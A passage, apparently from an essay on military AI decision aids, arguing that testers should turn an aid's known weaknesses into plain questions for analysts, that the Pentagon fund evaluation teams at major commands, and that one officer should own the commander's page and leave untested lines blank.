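The best reply is that staffs have always divided knowledge, and a fact only has to reach the person who needs it in a form they can use. A tester can't know about the tractors but can turn the aid's weakness into a question any analyst can answer, such as "Is the ground around the vehicle churned up?" The commander then sees both facts on the same page.

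This works only for weaknesses that testers have found. People who know both the software and the battlefield can help with the others. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the Pentagon's AI office to fund evaluation teams at the major commands. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office has a new name but the same mission. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also argue that faster processes seldom bring much improvement unless commands change who decides and who checks.

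One officer should also be responsible for the whole page, and should leave a line blank if nobody can fill it. A commander who sees a blank beside "Record in similar cases" knows that nobody has tested the aid on such cases, which a reassuring sentence about its overall accuracy would hide.
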